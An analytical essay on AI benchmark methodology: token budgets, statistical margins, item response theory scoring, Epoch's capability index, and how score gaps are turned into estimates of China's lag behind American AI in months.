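### The budget of effort

Models usually do better on long tasks when they can work for longer, so the tester has to set a limit. CAISI counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. It set a budget of one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half that on SWE-Bench Verified, with this formula:

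weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is everything the model writes. Total input counts a passage each time the model reads it, while unique input counts it once. The two differ because an agent rereads its history at every step.

In a hypothetical attempt at a PortBench task, a model works for 100 steps and writes 300,000 tokens. Its history grows to 400,000 tokens, and it rereads an average of 200,000 at each step, for a total input of 20 million. The output counts in full, the unique input adds 92,000 and the total input adds 400,000, so the attempt uses 792,000 weighted tokens and is within the budget. A second model that took the same steps but wrote twice as much would need 1,092,000, and CAISI's limit would stop it before it finished.

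The weights resemble token prices. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charged about 17% of the output-token price for an input token, and about 2% for an input token already in its cache. DeepSeek's ratios were 50% and 0.4%, so no single set of weights fits both companies. An equal budget still makes for a better comparison of models than no budget, though it favours models that reach an answer in few words.

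Limiting a model's effort during a test can also make its score understate its ability. UK AISI notes that such limits keep tests affordable and comparable but rest on the assumption that more effort would barely change the result. It adds that new evidence from cyber tasks casts doubt on this assumption. To avoid understating ability, CAISI sets reasoning effort high, using "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and "max" for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are the companies' own labels, and nobody has shown that they represent equal amounts of reasoning.

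### Safeguards on or off

A model that refuses a hacking task scores zero on it, even if it could have done the work. For its capability tests in July, CAISI therefore used versions of GPT-5.5 and of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with system-level safeguards disabled. These safeguards are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests or answers. Model-level safeguards, which are the refusals a model learns in training, stayed active in every model.

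Testing the American models without their filters puts the countries on a similar footing, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 from its weights also does so without the developer's filters. The American scores are therefore for versions the public can't use. They are the right scores for judging what American companies can build, but they overstate what an ordinary user could get the released versions to do.

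### Attempts and chance

Giving a mediocre model several attempts at a task can make it look excellent. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in five tries is 92%. Some testers report the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, known as pass@k, and others report the average success rate over all tries. Both measures are legitimate, but their scores cannot be compared with each other.

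Scores also depend by chance on which questions are chosen. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for one attempt at each of *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share the model gets right. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error is 5.5 points on a test of 30 questions, 3.9 points on 58 and 1.8 points on 285. The model's true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of its score, so a model that scores 90% on the 30-question test could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to nearly 100%.

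CAISI's published margins are much smaller than this. For example, CAISI reports a score of 98.6% (±0.8) for GLM-5.2 on OTIS-AIME-2025. One attempt per question could not produce that score, because each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. CAISI doesn't state the number of attempts, but its figures are consistent with 207 correct answers out of 210, or seven attempts at each question.

Repeating a 30-question mathematics test gives a more precise estimate of a model's accuracy on those questions, but helps less in estimating its accuracy on the larger set of possible questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* treats the two as separate measures. Suppose a model always answers 29 of the 30 questions correctly and always fails the last. Counting seven attempts at each question as 210 separate results gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.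 As an estimate of the model's accuracy in mathematics generally, the score has a standard error of 3.3 points, because the test still contains only 30 questions.

CAISI reports a score of 100.0% (±0.0) for GPT-5.5 on the same test. The formula for the uncertainty always gives zero when a model makes no mistakes, so the ±0.0 doesn't mean that the model is infallible. A model able to solve 90% of such problems would have about a 4% chance of getting 30 different ones all right.

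Margins of error matter most when two scores are close. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 4.1 points. Their scores have standard errors of 1.5 and 2.0 points respectively, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 2.0²), or 2.5 points, and the gap could be due to chance. Because both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question might show whether it is, but that requires the individual results.

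### What another laboratory would need

Most published results lack the details needed to repeat them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt or the limit on output. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

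CAISI wrote in January that consistent practices for reproducible testing are "only beginning to emerge". Its July report is much better than average when judged against the network's recommendations.

| What a report should state | What CAISI states for July | What a foreign laboratory would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Name and description of each test | The PortBench tasks |
| Model and where it ran | Weights from Hugging Face, or a cloud service | American versions without system-level safeguards |
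| Precision and serving | 8-bit GLM-5.2, types of chip | The serving software and its settings |
| Prompts | Z.ai's mathematics prompt in full | The prompts for tasks with tools |
| Harness and budget | Inspect's ReAct agent, weighted-token limits | The exact version of the code |
| Attempts and scoring | Average scores with standard errors | The number of attempts at each question |
| Records of the runs | Summary scores | Full logs of inputs, outputs and marking |

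Comparing scores requires particular care with the scoring rule. On PortBench, CAISI reports the "maximum" share of hidden tests that a program passed, and another laboratory would need to know whether that means the best of several attempts. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averages across tasks, which differs from ARC Prize's official method, so readers can't compare its figures with those on the public leaderboard. The questions can also change. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI warned that it had expanded its set of questions on censorship and that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

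Testers need to state the conditions of each run, even when they have a general policy, because a run may depart from it. ARC Prize publishes its model settings and replays of individual games, which is more than most testers do. But its testing policy limits any run on the semi-private set to $10,000, and the run in which Astra scored 62.7% cost $26,098, so a laboratory that followed the policy could not have repeated the result.

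If a laboratory in Shanghai had the missing settings, it could repeat most of CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, because the model's weights and most of the tests are public. To repeat the work on GPT-5.5, it would need OpenAI to supply the version without system-level safeguards, and to run PortBench, it would need the tasks from CAISI.

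## How many results become one capability score

CAISI's tests produce nine percentages for each AI model. A statistical method combines these into a single score, which was 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimate of the American lead starts from these scores, so the method's assumptions affect how large the gap looks.

### Why not take the average?

CAISI's own results show how a plain average can misrank models when a score is missing. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, has no score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles because the run had technical problems. It averages 72.8% over the other eight tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 72.1% over all nine, even though it matched or beat GPT-5.4 mini on every test they share. Its average is lower only because it includes the puzzles, on which it scored 46%.

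*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that an average over part of a benchmark mixes up a model's ability with the difficulty of the questions it was given. Comparing only shared tests would solve this problem for two models, but CAISI's chart covers 35, and models released years apart may have few useful tests in common. The missing scores also aren't random. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes an online textbook on AI measurement, notes that they carry information, because newer models tend to be more capable.

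Even in a complete table, percentage points are not all worth the same. A model that improves from 50% to 59% cuts its failures from 50 tasks in 100 to 41, while one that improves from 90% to 99% cuts them from ten to one. Both count as nine-point gains in an average, but the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise from 1 to 1.4 in the first case and from 9 to 99 in the second.

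### The one-parameter model

CAISI uses a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together.

Suppose that a model has strength *A*, a task has hardness *B*, and the odds of success are *A*/*B*. A model twice as strong then has twice the odds on every task. Writing *p* for the chance of success, θ for the logarithm of *A* and δ for the logarithm of *B* gives:

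ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − δ

Solving for *p* gives the formula CAISI uses:

*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. Statisticians call this the Rasch model, or the one-parameter logistic model, because tasks differ only in difficulty.

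The formula makes it possible to separate ability from difficulty. For two AI models attempting the same task, divide the chance that only the first succeeds by the chance that only the second does:

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

The task's difficulty cancels out. If the first model solves 60 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 15 that the first fails, the first has an estimated four times the second's odds of success on any task, regardless of how hard those tasks were. Tasks that both models solve or both fail don't affect this estimate.

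With many models, the analyst puts the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, and a computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit them. If a model wasn't tested on a task, the calculation ignores that empty cell, because other models' results are enough to estimate the task's difficulty. GPT-5.4 mini therefore gets no advantage from not having been tested on the puzzles. It scores 749, below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order.

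The one-parameter version of IRT doesn't give extra credit for hard tasks. If two models have attempted the same tasks, it ranks them by how many they solved, a property that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls the sufficiency of sum scores. Compared with counting solved tasks, the method changes only the distance between the two models' scores.

### What the points mean

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like chess Elo ratings. According to its July report, a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A gap of *g* points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(*g*/400), and one unit of θ equals about 174 points.

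GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by 460 points. Since 10^(460/400) is 14.1, GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task should be about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The difference in percentage points depends on the task.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | Its odds | GPT-5.5's predicted odds | GPT-5.5's predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14.1 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

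CAISI gives each score a 95% margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points, which corresponds to 11 to 18 times the odds.

The 93% applies to a single task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and the gap on a whole benchmark can be smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, an odds ratio of about 4 instead of 14. On CTF-Archive-Diamond the odds ratio is about 5. Much of the discrepancy may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If half of a benchmark's tasks were like the table's first row and half like its last, DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 80%, an odds ratio of 4, even though the odds ratio on every task would be 14. Checking whether this explains the whole discrepancy would require task-by-task results, which CAISI hasn't published.

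### How Epoch builds its index

Epoch AI often has only a model's total score on a benchmark, with no record of which tasks it solved. The method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out, therefore works on whole benchmarks:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The new term, α_b, is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. The paper fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, and chains of these links put every model on one scale. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's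 *Overview*.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, where the slope is 0.21, the same increase takes 13 points.

Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula alone doesn't determine the scale, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

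The table sets CAISI's scores from May beside Epoch AI's from September.

| Model | CAISI points (95% margin) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 149.2 (147.5 to 151.2) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 149.3 (147.8 to 151.0) |

The two sources rank the models in the same order, apart from a near-tie at the bottom. This gives some support to CAISI's result, but the evidence isn't fully independent because the benchmark suites overlap. The sources differ more on the gaps between models. Opus 4.6 is 43% of the way from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 61% of the way on Epoch's. There is also no fixed conversion between the scales. The 9.4-point ECI gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 7 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML.

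### One ability or several?

Both methods assume that a single number can describe what a model can do. The assumption is false in detail but works better than one might expect. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields. These figures probably overstate how well the assumption holds, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank the same way on almost any test. Comparing countries requires benchmarks to agree on models released in the same few months, and that agreement could be a good deal lower.

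Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component explained about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed for it, as a measure of general ability should. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at office tasks and operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the paper calls this component "Claudiness". Most models lacked some scores, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

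The post offers two explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each in turn because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the post takes the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world.

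A government should care which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, a Chinese model's high score on mathematics and programming is also evidence about its ability in military planning, even though nobody tested that. If the contingent explanation is right, the score is evidence about little beyond the tested fields.

A single overall score can mask differences between domains, as it did for GLM-5.2. CAISI fitted one IRT model to all its tests and another to its cyber tests alone. GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, overall, but level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in cyber. The ECI cannot be used to check the cyber result. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and that Epoch had to add 34 to compute a separate cyber score.

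### How weights change the result

CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five domains in May, and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. Among the nine tests it listed, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each alone in their domain and so count for a fifth of the total. PortBench counts for a tenth. The three tests with the widest gaps between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore carry half the weight. In simple percentages, GPT-5.5 leads by 20 points with this weighting, and by 14 if all nine tests count equally. (The fit behind the point scores also included older benchmarks, so the exact shares differ.)

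That doesn't make CAISI's weights unfair, since counting every test equally would give a third of the total to three very similar school mathematics competitions. The ECI has this kind of problem because it has no domain weights, so a field with many benchmarks counts for more. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the influence, even though no model's answers would change.

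Changing the weights can also reorder models. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have different strengths. Because both have scores on all nine tests, their order under the one-parameter model depends only on their weighted average scores, so the effect of other weights is easy to calculate.

| Domain | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Software engineering | 69.5% | 59.0% |
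| Natural sciences | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| Abstract reasoning | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| All five, equal weights | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| Science and mathematics only | 87.6% | 89.2% |

The Chinese model would lead on a suite of only science and mathematics. With all five domains included, it would lead only if mathematics had about 80% of the weight, which is hard to justify for any security purpose. Opus 4.6 would therefore stay ahead under most reasonable weightings of the five domains, but the size of its lead would depend on the weights.

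Other rankings depend more on which tests are included. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only cyber test in the May suite, GPT-5.5 beats Anthropic's Mythos Preview 70.5% to 65.6%. In July, CAISI added ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Averaging the two tests puts Mythos Preview ahead, 61.4% to 55.6%.

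### Equal sharpness

CAISI's formula has no slope parameter, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. In practice tasks differ, and a question with a wrong answer key doesn't separate them at all. The formula also lets a weak model's chance of success fall to zero, but a model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. Guessing on GPQA-Diamond could therefore make the older, weaker models in CAISI's chart look somewhat better than they were.

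CAISI chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but gives no figures for that performance. The choice is still defensible, because estimating a slope for every task takes a lot of data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which statisticians built the standard tools. The models' abilities may also fall into clusters. With 35 models, CAISI has at most 35 results per task.

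The S-shaped curve is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well. The data alone therefore don't determine which curve to use, and the distances between models depend partly on that choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to the ECI, comparing it to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. Countries can be ranked without equal steps, but converting the gap between them into months relies on distances.

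### Imputed scores and moving scales

CAISI imputed DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, using item response theory (IRT) to estimate it from part of the test. The usual method is to estimate the model's ability from the tasks it attempted, use that estimate and the known difficulty of each remaining task to calculate the model's chance of solving it, and average the results.

This can work well with few tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites researchers who used IRT to cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 questions. But CAISI doesn't say how many challenges it ran, and gives no margin of error for the 32%. It also doesn't say whether it calculated the ability behind the estimate from hacking challenges alone. If it used all the domains, DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength in mathematics would have raised its estimated hacking score. This matters because the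 test is the only one in its domain.

Scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can slightly shift the score of a model whose own results haven't changed, according to its *FAQ*. When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their original scale shrank from 1.05 to 0.99. The choice of benchmarks had a larger effect. When they refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, the estimated rate of progress mostly fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

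CAISI's scale has the same weakness. In July CAISI fitted its overall scores to a changed set of 15 benchmarks, so points on the July chart are not directly comparable with the scores of 1260 and 800 from May. A regulator who wrote a score of 1200 into a rule would also have to keep the difficulty value of every task fixed, or a model could cross the threshold because CAISI had tested another model.

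## How scores become a national lead in months

On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Few readers know what a 460-point gap means, so CAISI converted it into a lead of about eight months for its headline. The conversion requires the release dates of earlier American models and a rule for deciding which of them the Chinese model has matched. CAISI and Epoch AI use different rules, and the choice of rule can change the result by several months.

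### Fitting a line to each country

CAISI plots models' scores against their release dates. For each country, it fits a straight line to the record-setting models by least squares, a standard method for finding the line closest to a set of points. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or how long ago the American line reached the Chinese line's current height.

If the American line rises by *b* points a month and is now *V* points above the Chinese line, then:

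lag = *V*/*b*

CAISI hasn't published the slope, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out a day apart in April 2026. If each fell exactly on its country's line, a lag of eight months would mean that the American line rises by about 58 points a month, which raises the odds of solving a task by 39%. The margin of error on the gap between the two scores, about 40 points, would change the lag by only three weeks either way. The lines are probably a bigger source of error, because few models set national records and one unusually strong release can tilt a line. CAISI gives no margin of error for the eight months.

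If China lags by eight months, it will reach today's American level in eight months only if its line rises as fast as the American one. If its line rises only 80% as fast, China will need ten months, and by then the lag will have grown to ten months.

CAISI supports its estimate with a simpler comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. The two figures do not establish that China gained two months between May and July, because the July figure comes from a different model, a changed set of benchmarks and a match to one American model instead of a trend line.

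### Matching dates

Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day and averages it over the period, without fitting lines to the scores. For each day, it takes the ECI score of the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the leading American model's score was no more than one point higher. The lag is the number of days between the two dates. Epoch leaves out each country's first model because the data start in January 2023 and those models were probably not at the frontier.

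The table applies this rule to the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Day in 2026 | Best Chinese model (ECI) | Last day the US leader was no better | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 6 August 2025 | 236 days (7.8 months) |
| 31 March | Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.4) | 17 November 2025 | 134 days (4.4 months) |
| 18 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 17 November 2025 | 182 days (6.0 months) |
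| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 10 December 2025 | 160 days (5.3 months) |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 10 December 2025 | 217 days (7.1 months) |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 4 March 2026 | 134 days (4.4 months) |
| 13 August | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 4 March 2026 | 162 days (5.3 months) |

On 15 July, China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1, had been the best American model until 10 December 2025. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1, more than a point above Qwen3.7-Max. The lag on 15 July was therefore 217 days, counted from 10 December. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, the best American model until 4 March, so the lag fell to 134 days.

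Without a new Chinese record, the lag grows by one day every day. A Chinese release shortens it only if the new model catches up with another American record. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 both set Chinese records in April without changing the lag, whereas Qwen 3.6 Plus had cut it by more than three months with a gain of 1.2 points. The estimated lag would have been seven months on 15 July and four months the next day.

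Small errors in the scores matter for the same reason. If Kimi K3 had scored 0.2 points higher, it would have matched GPT-5.4 Pro, and the lag on 16 July would have been 85 days. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the American scores unchanged, the lag would be 5.3 months at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 months at the top.

Averaging over many days removes most of this jumpiness. Epoch's data to December 2025 give an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. For 1 January to 13 August 2026, the same rule and the September scores give an average of about six months.

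An American release has no immediate effect on this measure. When GPT-5.5 Pro raised the American record by three points on 23 April, the Chinese lag rose by one day, as it would have without the release. A large American advance affects the lag only later, if China takes longer than usual to match it.

### How eight points can be four months or eight

Another comparison by Epoch AI shows how much the conversion from points to months depends on the rule used. Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of 8 ECI points, which it put at four months. But Epoch also estimates that the world frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months.

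Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. For this comparison, Epoch replaced its one-point tolerance with a statistical test, resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This standard is generous because a model that is probably worse can still meet it. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

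The remaining month may reflect the uneven pace of American releases. The American record rose from 150.3 to 161.7 between 17 November 2025 and 23 April 2026, nearly twice as fast as the trend. When the leader improves quickly, the same number of points corresponds to less time. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

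DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag depends on the rule in the same way. Its ECI is 149.2, a level the 14-point trend had reached nine months before its release. Under Epoch's one-point rule, the best American model first surpassed that level six and a half months before the release. CAISI's estimate of eight months falls between the two. On Epoch's index, though, China had a higher-scoring model in April, Kimi K2.6. The two models' margins of error overlap, but using Kimi K2.6 puts China only five months behind. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model *it had evaluated*. A government that tests one Chinese model at a time may miss the best one and overstate the national lag.

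Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Epoch noted that nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, but Qwen 3.6 Plus, which set the Chinese record on 31 March, was available only through Alibaba's online service.

### Percentages

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites Stanford's AI Index for the claim that the gap had "effectively closed". By the Index's figures, the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

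China Daily doesn't say what the 2.7% is a percentage of. It appears to be the gap between two models' ratings on Arena, as a percentage of the lower rating. Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. It rates models much as chess federations rate players. For example, ratings of 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one would give this figure, since 1,503/1,464 is about 1.027.

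A ratio of such ratings is meaningless because the scale has no true zero. Only the difference between two ratings predicts how people will vote. Adding 1,000 to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but shrink the lead from 2.7% to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. CAISI's and Epoch's scores have the same limitation, so GPT-5.5's leads over DeepSeek V4 Pro of 58% in CAISI points and 6% on the ECI are also meaningless.

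The 39-point difference does have a meaning. The stronger model's expected share of the votes is:

1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

The American model would therefore win about 56 of every 100 comparisons. This small lead reflects users' preferences between answers to their own questions. Both models can probably answer many of those questions well, so the vote could be nearly even despite a wide gap on hard programming or hacking tasks.

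Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes a different percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, its estimate of the gap between US and Chinese AI averaged 10–15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Neither article explains the calculation, though ChinaTechNews mentions rankings on LiveBench, a public benchmark.

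If the percentages compare average benchmark scores, those scores at least have a true zero, but the percentages would shrink as models approached full marks. Suppose that an American model scores 80% and a Chinese one 68%, which is 15% lower. A year later they score 97% and 94%, and the Chinese score is only 3% lower. Yet the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes as the American one, and the ratio of their odds of success, the measure behind CAISI's scores, has risen slightly from 1.9 to 2.1, so by that measure China would have gained no ground.

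### The estimates side by side

Estimates in months from late 2026 mostly agree. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates six to seven months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that, according to Epoch, six to seven months separated GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The lowest estimate came from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. He gave no method, and Epoch's data contradict both figures.

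| Date | Estimate | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI | Date-matching on the ECI |
| March 2026 | 2.7% | AI Index, cited by China Daily | Apparently a ratio of Arena ratings |
| May 2026 | 8 months | CAISI | Trend lines, with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 2026 | 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Not stated |
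| July 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI | Release dates of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, which it found similar |
| October 2026 | 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily | Not stated |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Zhang, in China Daily | Personal judgement |
| November 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware | Forecast, assuming that limits on distillation work |
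| Late 2026 | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours | Scores on dozens of tests |
| Late 2026 | 6 to 7 months | ChinaTalk | Epoch's average and similar estimates |

The agreement on a gap of six to eight months is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk and Tom's Hardware both rely on Epoch. CAISI is the main independent check, but its benchmarks overlap with Epoch's. Still, nobody who has published a method puts the average gap below four months or, for recent models, above nine.

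### Is the gap widening?

The American lead widened in CAISI's May chart, stayed roughly constant in Artificial Analysis's data and shrank in Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages.

Another check is to count how long Chinese models took to beat each American record. In Epoch's September table, American models set ten records between September 2024 and February 2026 that Chinese models had beaten by mid-August. The wait ranged from under four months for Gemini 2.5 Pro to more than nine for OpenAI's o3, although those two models came out only 16 days apart. Chinese developers took seven and a half to nine and a half months to pass o3, o3-pro and GPT-5, and five to seven for the next four records. That suggests the lead narrowed somewhat in the first half of 2026, but the evidence is weak because the count leaves out records that Chinese models hadn't yet beaten, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's, which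 had already stood for more than five months.

The case for a widening gap got stronger in the autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line was at about 168 for that date, so the American frontier was about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch had also just changed its statistical method, but scores for recent models moved by only about a point on average. Tom's Hardware reports that on Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The Chinese score is 28% lower, whereas China Daily had reported a gap of 3% a month earlier. Part of the gap is due to benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

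Tom's Hardware's figure of nine months is a forecast that assumes tighter rules on renting chips in other Asian countries and stronger defences against distillation will slow Chinese companies. That is plausible, but Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM 5.3 is close to the average since 2023.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. If American progress speeds up and China keeps following at the same distance in time, the gap in points widens while the lag in months stays constant. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up. A country can improve very fast and still remain six months behind. The evidence seems to me to favor a roughly constant lag over a shrinking or growing one, though the effect of Fable 5.2 won't be clear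 until a Chinese model matches it.

### Hidden models, release dates and nationality

Both methods date a model by its release, although its developer may have had it for months. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Its author adds two months to the lead as a personal estimate. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equal one in September. The releases are five months apart, but the American company had the capability eight months earlier. Strong unreleased models in China would lower the estimate.

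Anything that delays a Chinese record score adds to the lag. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A delay for that reason would reflect a real weakness, but a safety review or a marketing decision could lengthen the lag just as much.

Even the recorded dates can be wrong. One row of Epoch's older data lists a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 under September 2024, when it would have been the best model in the world. Epoch evidently didn't use that date, since it reports that every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

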